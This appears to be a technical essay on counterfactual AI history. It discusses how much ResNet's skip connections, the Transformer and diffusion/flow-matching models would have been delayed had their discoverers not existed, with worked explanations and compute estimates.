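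In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues at Google trained a plain convolutional network with 10,000 layers and no shortcuts by choosing its starting weights very carefully. Their method took a good deal of theory to find and is less convenient than adding a block's input to its output. Still, it shows that Oyedotun, Al Ismaeil and Aouada (2020) go too far in *Why is Everyone Training Very Deep Neural Network with Skip Connections?* when they call networks without shortcuts "absolutely untrainable beyond some depth".

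The shortcut also does not need a weight of exactly 1. *Residual Connections Harm Self-Supervised Abstract Feature Learning* describes networks whose shortcuts get weaker with depth according to a fixed formula. The networks remained trainable, and in one case accuracy on ImageNet rose from 67.8 to 72.7 percent.

Extreme depth also turned out to matter less than it seemed to in December 2015. A year later, Greff and colleagues pointed out that shallower networks had already beaten the deep ResNets on all of the ResNets' original benchmarks. Without shortcuts, researchers would mainly have lacked an easy way to train networks of 50 to 150 layers.

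### A world without ResNet

If the Microsoft team had still won the contest but not published its December paper, the delay would have been a few months at most, because other researchers would have wanted to know how the team won.

Without the ResNet team, someone would have had to put highway layers into a large image network with batch normalization. The highway team was well placed to do it, but had tested its networks only on small images and wrote that it was not aiming for the best possible scores. Google's researchers had developed batch normalization and held the previous best result on ImageNet. Either group might have managed it by the end of 2016, delaying the demonstration by about a year. The delay could have been two years, since the comparison that later vindicated the gates used ResNet's layout.

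The plain form might have taken a little longer to find, but researchers routinely remove parts of a network to see which ones matter, and somebody would probably have tried fixing both gates at 1. Until then, researchers would have used gated layers, which are harder to program and need extra weights but were almost as accurate in the 50-layer test.

The contest results are consistent with only a short delay in progress had ResNet not appeared. ResNet's error rate was 26 percent lower than the previous best, which dated from early 2015 and was itself 28 percent lower than that of the 2014 contest winner. Two improvements are too few to establish a trend, but ResNet's was similar in size to the one before it, which was achieved by other means.

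Without highway networks, ResNet would probably have been delayed little if at all, unless the Microsoft team took more from them than its paper suggests. Without either team, researchers would still have had the other LSTM-inspired design and the work on initialization, but the delay might have been two or three years. By then the lack of shortcuts would have begun to matter more, because attention-based networks rely on them in a way that convolutional networks never did, as Ji et al. (2025) argue in *Always Skip Attention*.

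## The Transformer, 2017

In June 2017 eight researchers working at Google introduced the *Transformer*, a translation network that used attention in place of recurrence and had a shortcut around every step (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*). Nearly all later large language models use this design or a close variant, so delaying it would probably have mattered more than delaying ResNet. As far as anyone knows, no other team had the same design ready that summer. Merton would reply that anyone close to it stopped working on it after reading the paper.

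### How it works

In the translation networks of 2014, the decoder used attention to draw on the source sentence, but a recurrent network still processed that sentence word by word. A Transformer also uses attention among the words of a single sentence, which is called *self-attention*. In the sentence "Maria dropped the vase and it broke", for example, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each word's vector. To update the vector for "it", the network scores the query for "it" against every word's key, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values. If "vase" gets most of the weight, the new vector for "it" carries information about the vase.

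After the attention step, a small ordinary network processes each word's vector separately. Each step's input is added to its output, followed by *layer normalization*, which recenters and rescales the numbers in each vector. The original encoder stacks six such layers. The decoder has six more, which also apply attention to the encoder's output. During training, the decoder receives the whole correct translation at once, with the scores for later words set to minus infinity. The softmax then gives those words a weight of zero, so the network can't copy the next word.

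In a recurrent layer, the calculation for the fortieth word can't start until the thirty-ninth is finished. In a Transformer layer, the calculation for one word doesn't depend on the result for another, so a GPU can process all 40 words together. Self-attention also takes less arithmetic for short texts. With n words and vectors of d numbers, the work grows as n²d for self-attention and as nd² for a recurrent layer. For 40 words and 512 numbers, that is about 0.8 million against 10.5 million. With vectors of that size, the recurrent layer takes less arithmetic once the text is longer than 512 words. Self-attention also carries information from the first of 40 words to the last in one step instead of 39, and the error signal travels back in one step too.

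### Old parts and new ones

At least three teams had already used attention within one sentence. In January 2016, Cheng, Dong and Lapata built it into an LSTM. In March 2017, Lin and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, used it to condense the output of a recurrent network into several weighted averages of the same sentence. Parikh and colleagues at Google, including Jakob Uszkoreit, used attention without a recurrent network in 2016, but on the easier task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Uszkoreit later proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention in the Transformer project.

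Other teams had already replaced recurrence with convolutions in translation models. ByteNet, from DeepMind in October 2016, and ConvS2S, from Facebook in May 2017, processed all the words of a source sentence at once. But a convolution kernel covers only a few neighboring words, so connecting distant words takes several layers. The number of operations needed to connect two words grows linearly with the distance between them in ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet.

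| Part of the Transformer | Did it exist before June 2017? |
|---|---|
| Attention to the source sentence | Yes, from 2014 |
| Attention within one sentence | Yes, from 2016, usually with a recurrent network |
| Translating without recurrence | Yes, with convolutions |
| Shortcuts | Yes, from 2015 |
| Layer normalization | Yes, from 2016 |
| Position codes | Yes, learned ones in ConvS2S; the sine and cosine formula was new |
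| Several attention heads | New in this form |
| Scaled scores | New |
| Translation with neither recurrence nor convolution | New |

Position codes are necessary because self-attention ignores word order. Without them, each word would have the same vector in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog." The Transformer adds a position code, computed from sine and cosine waves of different lengths, to each word's vector.

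A *head* is one complete set of queries, keys and values. A single head produces only one weighted average for each word. Updating the vector for "broke" might require knowing both what broke and who dropped it, and a single average blurs the two. The Transformer runs eight heads in parallel, each on vectors of 64 numbers instead of 512, which takes about the same total computation as one large head.

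Scaling keeps the scores from growing too large when vectors are long. If the numbers in a query and a key are random, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product of two 64-number vectors has a variance of 64, so a typical score is about 8 in size. Two words with scores of 8 and 0 would get weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. A small change in either score would hardly move those weights, so the slopes used in backpropagation would be close to zero. Dividing by √64 = 8 changes the scores to 1 and 0, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

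None of these three additions seems to have been essential. On a German development set, Vaswani and colleagues got a BLEU score of 25.8 with eight heads and 24.9 with one, and 32 heads also did slightly worse than eight. With learned position codes like those in ConvS2S, the model scored 25.7. They didn't report a test of scaling alone, but the Montreal team's method of computing attention scores with a small neural network could have replaced it, though it was slower. A rival team willing to drop recurrence could have left out all three additions and kept most of the benefit.

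### Translation scores and training cost

The team trained two networks on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model, with 65 million weights, took 12 hours, and the big one, with 213 million, took three and a half days. The table compares them with the best earlier systems. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several networks.

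| System | English–German BLEU | Cost | English–French BLEU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent network with attention | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 | 40.46 | 150 |
| Google's recurrent mixture of experts | 26.03 | 20 | 40.56 | 120 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 77 | 41.29 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

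The German result is more impressive than the French one. In German, the base model beat every earlier system, including the ensembles, with about a third of the training compute of a single ConvS2S. In French, the base model scored below every earlier system in the table, but the big model beat the best single network by 1.2 points with about a fifth of the compute. (One passage of the paper gives the big model's French score as 41.0 instead of 41.8, which would put it slightly behind the ConvS2S ensemble.) The size of the saving depends on which rows are compared, and a 2021 analysis of the same table found anything from no speedup to more than 300-fold.

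Recurrent translation was also improving. The Montreal team's best network scored 28.45 in French in 2014, and by early 2017 a recurrent network with attention had passed 40. Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, but a gain of roughly 12 points in under three years is much larger than the one point or so that the Transformer added. For translation alone, the field would have lost rather little without the Transformer. It mattered more for language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, and which companies later trained with hundreds of thousands of times more computing power.

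### The argument over a world without it

In 2021 an online discussion about whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps turned to what would have happened without the Transformer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had not counted the step from LSTMs to Transformers as a big jump, because its measured effect was not that large. This drew an objection from the writer gwern, who has also argued that deep learning had to wait for cheap hardware.

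According to gwern, "nothing" would have happened without Transformers, because recurrent networks, unlike Transformers, did not scale well with more computing power. LSTMs with more than 100 million weights were rare because they performed poorly beyond that size. Without Transformers, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a giant recurrent network that failed. Everyone would then have kept using small networks, and language modeling would have leveled off as a mature technology, much as aviation never reached the speeds projected in the 1950s. As evidence, gwern noted that no recurrent network that scaled well had appeared in the meantime.

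Christiano answered that nobody can observe a counterfactual, because it depends on what other researchers would have done and how well that would have worked. He pointed out that LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017, and asked whether gwern was imagining that attention never caught on, or that everyone used it for translation but nobody thought of applying it within a sentence. Christiano agreed that the Transformer was a big deal, but he called gwern's version of the counterfactual a bad guess and wanted to bet on their disagreement.

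On the evidence available in 2021, Christiano had the stronger argument. Once Transformers existed, few people had a reason to spend years fixing LSTMs, so the lack of a good large LSTM is weak evidence about what would have happened without Transformers. But gwern's claim about scaling was empirical, and researchers have since measured it more carefully.

### How much computing power it saved

As training compute C grows, the part of a network's loss that training can remove usually shrinks in proportion to 1/Cᵇ, where a larger b means faster improvement. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that b was about 0.167 for LSTM speech models and 0.197 for Transformer speech models. The compute C′ that a Transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with C therefore grows as C^(0.167/0.197), or about C^0.85, and the ratio C/C′ grows as about C^0.15. This ratio is the Transformer's *compute-equivalent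 gain*, the factor by which an LSTM's training compute would have to rise to match it. With these exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain about 2.9 times larger.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), used published results to estimate the gain from the Transformer. They fitted a formula to 103 Transformers and 127 other language models, most of them recurrent, and found that using a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by 4.6 percent. Loss falls so slowly with compute that another architecture would need about 7.2 times as much compute to match that reduction (95 percent interval 3.3 to 45.7). The central estimate equals nearly two years of progress in training methods.

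Their formula gives Transformers the same percentage advantage at every scale, so it largely rules out by assumption the effect gwern described. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues instead trained their own LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate the gain at about 77-fold for 2017 training budgets and extrapolate to 352-fold for 2023 budgets.

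These are much larger than 7.2, and both call for caution. The biggest LSTM in the experiments had only 20.5 million weights, so the 2023 figure is extrapolated very far beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier research on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that more tuning might have improved theirs, whereas the field has spent years learning how to tune Transformers. They describe their 77-fold estimate as slightly above a 60-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues. That seems to be a mix-up with a 61-fold figure that Ho's team quotes from Hernandez and Brown, who compared the Transformer with a 2014 translation network. That network encoded each sentence as a single fixed-length vector, so the 61-fold gain includes whatever attention had already contributed before 2017.

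The same problem affects the new experiments. Their baseline is a single-layer LSTM without attention, and Christiano's point was that researchers in 2017 already had something better. A graph from a 2020 OpenAI paper that gwern cited suggests that the choice of baseline matters a good deal. In it, LSTMs predict words near the start of a passage about as well as Transformers do, but fall behind on later words, where a network has more text to remember. Attention was invented to fix that weakness. An LSTM with attention over its own earlier states, roughly what Cheng and colleagues built in 2016, would presumably have fallen less far behind. It would still have been slow to train, because it has to process each word before starting the next.

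Even on the unfavorable comparison, recurrent language models would have kept improving with scale, which is more than "nothing", though with a large and slowly growing penalty. The computing budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 5,000-fold over six years, while the estimated penalty for using an LSTM grew less than fivefold, from 77-fold to 352-fold. However, the experiments can't rule out the stall gwern predicted, because they stop well short of the 100 million weights at which gwern expected it to begin.

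### Recurrent networks after the Transformer

Since 2021 recurrent networks that scale well have turned up after all. Most of them get around the problem of waiting by simplifying the recurrence. An LSTM's gates depend on its previous output, so each step has to finish before the next can begin. Suppose instead that the state s changes by the rule s ← as + x, where a and x depend only on the current word. Two steps in a row give

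s₂ = a₂(a₁s₀ + x₁) + x₂ = (a₂a₁)s₀ + (a₂x₁ + x₂)

which has the same form as one step. A GPU can therefore merge neighboring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and get through 40 words in six rounds instead of 40.

Mamba, a 2023 design, uses a recurrence of this kind, and gwern's *‘RNN’ directory* lists a burst of related work from 2024, including Feng and colleagues' *Were RNNs All We Needed?* The same year, Sepp Hochreiter's group published xLSTM, a revised LSTM. One of its two kinds of memory cell stores keys and values in a single table, much as the fast weights of 1991 did, and its steps can be computed in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues left xLSTM out of their comparison because they wanted an LSTM from before the Transformer.

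The most successful of these designs keep some ordinary attention. In 2025 the Chinese teams behind the Qwen and Kimi models each released a hybrid in which every three layers of linear attention, which works like a recurrent network, are followed by one layer of full attention. A fixed-size memory takes little computation but loses details, which the full-attention layers can look up. Another title in gwern's list, *Just Read Twice*, by Arora and colleagues, is about closing "the recall gap" for recurrent models, which is the same weakness.

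These networks are evidence that recurrence is not a dead end. They are much weaker evidence of how soon anyone would have built them without the Transformer, because their designers knew it well. The designers reused its arrangement of layers, shortcuts and normalization, and had its results as a target. *The Mamba in the Llama*, also from 2024, even converts a trained Transformer into a hybrid. In 2017 nobody could have been sure that a language model with billions of weights was worth building.

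However, the merging trick is simple algebra and did not depend on the Transformer. If plain LSTMs had been the only obstacle to better language models, more people would have looked for a way around them, and some would probably have found the trick before 2023.

### How long the delay would have been

If the researchers had done the same work but not released "Attention Is All You Need" in June 2017, they would still have had a working network, its code and the best English-to-German translation scores to date. They would have published within months.

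Losing the eight researchers would have been more serious. They were harder to replace than a list of the Transformer's older components suggests, because some of them had also worked on its precursors. Without Uszkoreit, the 2016 work on attention without recurrence might have been missing too. Noam Shazeer, who proposed the multiple attention heads, the scaling and the sine-wave position codes, had also led the work on the mixture-of-experts network that held the best earlier scores for a single network. The design also took a great deal of trial and error. By the team's own account, Niki Parmar alone tried "countless model variants".

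The timing suggests that somebody else would have invented the Transformer fairly soon. Shortcut connections date from December 2015 and layer normalization from July 2016, so the Transformer came less than a year after the newest of the existing components it used. Hardware had been good enough for longer. At the speed Vaswani and colleagues assume for a K40, a graphics card from 2013, training the base model would have taken about ten days on a single card. Earlier ideas were the limiting input, and by 2017 everyone in the field had them.

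Facebook's ConvS2S team was the closest to the Transformer. Its model already had parallel processing, position codes, shortcut connections and attention between the source and target sentences. The team only had to replace the convolutions with attention inside each sentence. One member, Michael Auli, had coauthored a Transformer language model by 2018, so the group clearly had the skill. It is less clear that it would have had the idea, because ConvS2S had just beaten Google's recurrent network and the team had little reason to abandon convolutions.

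*You Could've Invented Transformers*, a tutorial that gwern sketched in 2025, tries to make the design look natural by deriving it step by step from simple word counts. Gwern considers the hardest step to be the one from convolutions whose weights depend on the nearby words to attention over the whole text. But those convolutions date from 2019, and another intermediate step, a network that mixes words with fixed weights, dates from 2021, so both came after the Transformer. In the 2021 argument, gwern had said that people arrived at such fixed-weight networks by removing pieces from the Transformer. The derivation is therefore a good way to teach the design but a doubtful guide to how anyone would have found it.

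Without the Google team, the Transformer would perhaps have arrived one to two years later. The delay could have been closer to one year in translation, where several large groups were competing on the same test sentences. It might have been longer for language models, because the Transformer's advantage is small in small networks, according to Gundlach and colleagues. A student who tried self-attention on a modest data set might have seen little or no improvement and dropped the idea.

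Gwern described a different world, in which nobody builds a network on self-attention without recurrence for many years. That is hard to believe, because so many of the parts were already known, and Christiano said much the same. In that world, translation would have kept improving with recurrent and convolutional networks. Large language models would have cost between several times and several hundred times as much to train. A 77-fold increase in cost equals about three years of growth in budgets. If budgets had kept growing at the same rate, the delay would have been two to four years. The assumption of steady growth is the weakest, because companies paid for larger models after seeing what the smaller ones could do, and worse early results might have discouraged them.

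## Diffusion and score-based image generators, 2015 to 2022

An image generator produces new pictures that resemble those in its training set. From 2014 the leading generators were *generative adversarial networks*, or GANs, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. By 2022 *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove the noise in many small steps, had overtaken GANs and were the basis of OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Diffusion models came from two lines of research that had little contact until 2019 and merged in 2020. In the autumn of 2022, three teams published nearly the same refinement within a month.

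### Removing noise step by step

Around 2014 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with a side interest in thermodynamics. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* explains his idea with a drop of ink in water. The drop starts as a complicated shape and spreads until the water is an even pale blue. Physicists can describe each small step of the spreading in reverse as well as forward.

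Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, applied this to images. Their forward process shrinks every pixel value slightly and adds a little *Gaussian noise*, made of random numbers z from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ z

With βₜ = 0.02, one step shrinks a pixel value of 0.5 to 0.495 and adds noise with a typical size of 0.14. After 1,000 steps, almost nothing is left of the picture.

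A network then learns to undo one step at a time. Many different images could have led to a given noisy one. Their probabilities could in general have any shape, but when the steps are small they also follow a curve close to a bell curve, so the network only has to output an average and a variance for each pixel. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the learned step 1,000 times.

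The team trained its network to raise a *variational bound*, which is a lower limit on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each training image. Raising the bound therefore tends to raise the probability. The bound is mostly a sum with one term per step, and each term compares two bell curves using a known formula.

### Following the slope

The other line of research came from statistics. The *probability density* p(x) can be pictured as the height of a landscape over all possible images. Images like those in the training set lie on hills, and random static lies on the plains. The heights are hard to learn because the total volume under the landscape has to equal 1, and nobody can compute that volume for images made up of thousands of numbers.

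The slope of log p avoids the problem. If p(x) = φ(x)/Z, where Z is the unknown volume, then log p = log φ − log Z. Z is the same everywhere, so it drops out of the slope. Statisticians call this slope the *score*, which is unrelated to the scores in attention.

In 2005 Aapo Hyvärinen found a way to learn the score from examples without knowing its true value at any point. For a deep network, however, his *score matching* requires the derivative of each output with respect to the matching input, which takes thousands of backward passes for even a tiny color image. In 2011 Pascal Vincent avoided these passes by adding noise to the training examples. Given a clean image x and a noisy copy x̃ = x + σz, where z is Gaussian noise, the network learns to predict (x − x̃)/σ², which points from the noisy image back to the clean one. This target is always known because the training program adds the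 noise, and the best possible prediction equals the score of the noisy images.

A program that knows the score can make images by *Langevin dynamics*. It repeatedly takes a small step uphill and adds a random jolt:

x ← x + (δ/2) × score + √δ z

The jolts keep it from settling on one peak, and over enough steps it visits each region in proportion to its probability.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, explained why Langevin dynamics with learned gradients had failed for images. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the network gets no training examples from the regions where sampling starts, and its gradient estimates there are poor. In a test with two distant clusters, one holding a fifth of the data and the other the rest, Langevin dynamics got the proportions wrong even with exact gradients, because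 the gradient near one cluster carries almost no information about the size of the other.

Song and Ermon addressed this by training a single network at ten noise levels. Heavy noise spreads the data into regions that otherwise contain little of it, while light noise leaves the images almost unchanged. To generate an image, the program takes 100 steps at each level, from the noisiest to the cleanest. When Song and Ermon used only the lightest level, the program failed to produce reasonable images.

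### Predicted noise is a slope

In June 2020 Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, joined the two lines. Sums of bell-curve noise are themselves bell-curve noise, so a program can jump from an original image x₀ to any step of the forward process at once:

xₜ = a x₀ + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and a falls from almost 1 at the first step to about 0.006 at the last. The Berkeley team trained its network to predict ε from xₜ and the step number. The prediction turns out to be the score, up to a known factor:

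1. For a given x₀, xₜ follows a bell curve around a x₀ with variance b². The logarithm of its density is −(xₜ − a x₀)²/(2b²) plus a constant.
2. The slope of this is −(xₜ − a x₀)/b². Since xₜ − a x₀ = bε, the slope equals −ε/b.
3. Many originals could have led to the same xₜ. The score of the noisy images as a whole is the average of −ε/b over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is.
4. A network that minimizes its squared error in ε learns exactly this weighted average of ε. The score is therefore −(predicted noise)/b.

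For example, suppose an image is a single pixel, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. (In Ho and colleagues' schedule, this happens after about 207 steps.) Suppose also that the noisy pixel is 0.2. If the original was 1, the noise was (0.2 − 0.8)/0.6 = −1. If it was −1, the noise was (0.2 + 0.8)/0.6 = 1.67. Small noise is more likely than large noise, and by the bell curve, the two cases have probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. The best prediction of the noise is their weighted average, −0.22, so the score is 0.22/0.6 = 0.37. Because the score is positive, the density rises toward 1, the more likely original. Calculating the density directly confirms this, since its logarithm rises by 0.00037 when the pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.201.

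### A common equation

In November 2020 Song, Sohl-Dickstein, Ermon and three others put both methods into a single form in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. Bain Capital Ventures' *Diffusion Without Tears*, a primer for a set of interviews with participants, goes through the mathematics. When the steps become infinitely small, adding noise becomes

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

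where f is a steady drift, dw is a random jolt and g sets its size. For small β, √(1 − β) is about 1 − β/2, so a diffusion step has f = −½βx and g = √β. Song and Ermon added noise without shrinking the image, so their version has f = 0. In both cases the process runs backward according to

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² × score] dt + g(t) dw̄

with time going from high to low and dw̄ a jolt in reversed time. The score is the only unknown, and either kind of network supplies it. Song has recalled that the simplicity of this equation surprised the team. Brian Anderson, a control theorist, had published it in 1982.

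A third equation has no random noise: dx = [f(x, t) − ½g(t)² × score] dt. It gives the same distribution of images at every moment as the other two, but each image follows a smooth path, which a program can trace in fewer steps. The three teams of 2022 built on this idea.

Researchers usually measure the quality of such images by the *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID, which compares generated images with real ones using features extracted by an image-recognition network. A lower FID is better. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs also used to test highway networks and ResNet. The networks in the table were not given the category of the image to generate.

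| Method | Date | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues | March 2015 | not measured |
| A leading GAN of 2017 | 2017 | 36.4 |
| A leading GAN of 2018 | 2018 | 21.7 |
| Score-based, Song and Ermon | July 2019 | 25.32 |
| StyleGAN2 with data augmentation, a GAN | June 2020 | 3.26 |
| Diffusion, Ho and colleagues | June 2020 | 3.17 |
| Continuous-time form | November 2020 | 2.20 |

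The score of 3.17 compares the generated images with the training images, as was standard. Against the test images, it was 5.24. FID was introduced in 2017, so the 2015 team could not have reported it. They reported a log likelihood of 5.4 bits per pixel, where higher is better. Ho and colleagues list 5.40 next to their own 3.75 in a column where lower is better, but the two numbers measure different things.

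### Four quiet years

In 2015 diffusion showed some promise on simple images. On handwritten digits, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues' model had an estimated log likelihood of 317 bits, against 325 for the original GAN, and on artificial pictures of overlapping discs it beat the previous best method. It did much worse on photographs. Sohl-Dickstein remembers squinting at a colored blob and thinking it looked like a truck. GANs made sharper images and needed only one pass through a network, while diffusion needed 1,000. Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine that he doubted anyone found the method exciting at the time. He was still presenting it in March 2017, in a talk titled, like the 2015 paper, *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2017).

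Ho and colleagues' experiments help to separate the causes, because they also trained their modern network on the old variational bound:

| What the network predicts | Loss | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Average and variance of the previous image | bound | 23.69 |
| Average of the previous image only | bound | 13.22 |
| Noise | bound | 13.51 |
| Average of the previous image only | plain squared error | training failed |
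| Noise | plain squared error | 3.17 |

The first row is the closest to the 2015 recipe. With a modern network, that recipe comes close to a good 2018 GAN, and it does much better than that GAN if the variances are fixed in advance. So the network was probably the main reason the first images were so poor.

The 2015 network had convolutions at several scales but no shortcut connections, which ResNet made popular nine months later. Ho's team used a *U-Net*, which shrinks an image in stages and enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of the same size. They built it from residual blocks, added self-attention, and encoded the step number with the Transformer's sine-wave codes. The need for these earlier ideas does not fully explain the delay, because the main parts had been available for three years. PixelCNN++, the image model whose layout they followed, came out in January 2017,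 and the Transformer followed in June.

Training with plain squared error instead of the variational bound lowered the FID from about 13 to about 3. In the bound, an error at step 2, where the image has hardly any noise, counts more than 40 times as much as the same error at step 207. Much of the training therefore goes toward details that nobody can see. Plain squared error counts all steps equally, which shifts training toward the noisier steps, where the program sets the large shapes.

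This improvement was hard to find by accident for two reasons. As the table shows, predicting noise helped only with the new loss, which did not work on its own. Someone who tried either change alone would have concluded it was useless. The better images also came with a slightly worse likelihood, 3.75 bits per number instead of 3.70. Researchers who judged their models by likelihood, as the 2015 team did, would have thought the change was a mistake.

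The new loss was close to one that Song and Ermon already used, as Ho and colleagues point out. Song and Ermon multiplied Vincent's squared error by σ² so that all noise levels would count about equally. If s is the network's estimate of the score, the result is proportional to (z + σs)², which is the squared error of a network that predicts the noise z as −σs.

Computing power is a weaker explanation for the delay. The CIFAR-10 network in "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" (2020) took 10.6 hours to train on a machine comparable to eight Nvidia V100 cards, or about 85 card-hours. If a good 2015 card was five times slower, it would have needed two and a half weeks, and a small group of them only a few days. Song and Ermon used two gaming cards. Larger pictures took much longer, and one network for 256 × 256 bedroom scenes trained for nearly two weeks on the same eight-card machine.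 Sampling also slowed experiments. Generating 50,000 small images to measure an FID took that machine nearly an hour and would have taken a single 2015 card a day and a half.

GANs were already producing better images every year, which probably explains why so few people tried to improve diffusion. But a group that used the 2015 method with a good network in 2017 might well have beaten that year's GANs on CIFAR-10. Nobody seems to have made a serious attempt before Ho, who had just finished a doctorate on generative models. He told Quanta Magazine that he knew he needed "great-looking samples" to get other researchers' attention.

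### What each side knew

By his account, Song learned of diffusion models only after his 2019 paper with Ermon appeared, when Sohl-Dickstein emailed him to point out the close connection. The first version of the paper does not cite the 2015 diffusion paper, which fits his account.

The 2015 diffusion team knew more about the other line of work, score matching. They cite Hyvärinen's score matching in a long list of existing methods, but not Vincent's version, which would have led them more directly to the connection. They also thank Diederik Kingma and Ben Poole for discussions. Kingma had worked on score matching for images with Yann LeCun in 2010, and both he and Poole coauthored the unifying paper in 2020. So at least one person knew something of both lines in 2015, yet the connection took another five years to appear in print.

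The two lines shared older sources, as the attention papers of 2014 may have. Both teams say they drew on annealed importance sampling, a 2001 technique by the statistician Radford Neal that moves gradually from an easy distribution to a hard one. Both also discuss generative stochastic networks, an earlier method that makes samples by repeated denoising.

Song and Ermon's 2019 work was partly a rediscovery. Its core was a network that removes noise at many levels and turns static into pictures, which a competent reader of the 2015 paper could have programmed. Their loss function was new to this setting and proved very useful.

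Participants have since written much of the history. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph by Chieh-Hsin Lai with Song and Ermon among its coauthors, aims to trace where the main ideas came from and how they relate. In Sony AI's *On Writing The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2026), Lai describes the book as a guide to a field crowded with acronyms. In *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues call diffusion, score-based models and the newer flow matching "the same recipe with different prediction targets". The mathematics supports this view, but the connection is easier to see in hindsight. Sander Dieleman's *Perspectives on diffusion* (2023) treats the contributions separately, describing the 2020 diffusion paper and the score-based work as the blueprint for modern models.

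### Three papers in a month

By 2022 image-generation researchers knew that diffusion models made good images but were slow. The smooth-path equation could speed them up, but using it meant choosing a noising process, learning the score and then working out the path. Three teams found that a network could learn the path directly.

A straight line joins a noise image z to a training image x through the points xₜ = (1 − t)z + tx, with noise at t = 0 and the image at t = 1. As t increases, xₜ moves along this line at the constant velocity x − z. The network receives xₜ and t, and training minimizes its squared error in predicting x − z. Many lines pass through the same point, so the network learns their average velocity there, much as Ho's network learns the average noise. To generate a new image, a program starts from fresh noise and follows these average velocities.

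If a pixel has z = −0.5 and x = 1, its value at t = 0.4 is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.1, and the velocity to predict is x − z = 1.5. A network that predicts the noise z could give the same velocity, because x − z = (xₜ − z)/t = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. So when one end of the path is Gaussian noise, the new method differs from diffusion mainly in the choice of path and the weighting of the loss.

| Name and team | Online | Path | CIFAR-10 FID |
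|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified flow (Liu, Gong and Liu, Texas) | 7 September 2022 | straight lines | 2.58 |
| Stochastic interpolants (Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, New York) | 30 September 2022 | any smooth path, with sine and cosine as the main example | 10.27 |
| Flow matching (Lipman and colleagues, Meta and the Weizmann Institute) | 6 October 2022 | a family that includes diffusion paths and straight lines | 6.35 |

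The losses are the same apart from the path. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden minimize v² − 2uv, where v is the network's velocity and u the true one. This is the squared error (v − u)² without the term u², which the network can't affect. The teams' later work differed. The Texas team retrained its network on pairs of noise and image that the network had produced, which straightens the paths further, so one or two steps can be enough. The spread in FID probably reflects how much work each team put into its networks, since the losses hardly differ.

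The Texas paper came first, so it could not have cited the others. Lipman and colleagues describe the other two as concurrent in their published version. The dates are better evidence of independent work than the citations. All three papers went to the same conference, whose deadline was 28 September, three weeks after the Texas paper appeared. It is unlikely that two other teams read it, developed their own theory, trained networks on several datasets and wrote up the results in that time. Later researchers usually cite the three together, the kind of pattern researchers look for when they use citations to identify multiple discoveries.

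But all three teams started from the smooth-path equation, which had been public since November 2020. In February 2022 Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho had also trained diffusion networks to predict the velocity along a sine-and-cosine path, because it made fast sampling more stable. Their method was very close to Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden's main example, which came seven months later, but it lacked the general theory.

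In 2015 few people had a reason to combine thermodynamics with score matching, and researchers in the two areas were trying to solve different problems. By 2022 hundreds of people had read the same papers and wanted to fix the same fault. The short gap between discoveries in 2022 is therefore good evidence that someone else would soon have made the same discovery. The four-year gap after 2015 doesn't show that the earlier discoverers were irreplaceable, because it mostly reflects how few people were looking.

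### What would have been late

Without the 2015 paper, the idea of learning to reverse a noising process would have appeared about four years later, in the form Song and Ermon developed without relying on that paper. Ho would have had no diffusion model to improve, but the better network he used would also have helped a score-based model, so convincing images would have been delayed by a year at most.

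Losing Song and Ermon's paper might have caused a longer delay. Ho and colleagues count the link between diffusion and score matching among their main contributions, and the loss weighting that improved their images resembles Song and Ermon's. Without the earlier paper, they might have stopped at an FID of about 13, good for a little-known method but far behind the best GAN of 2020. Somebody would probably have simplified the loss eventually, if only because plain squared error is easier to program. A delay of one to two years seems a reasonable guess.

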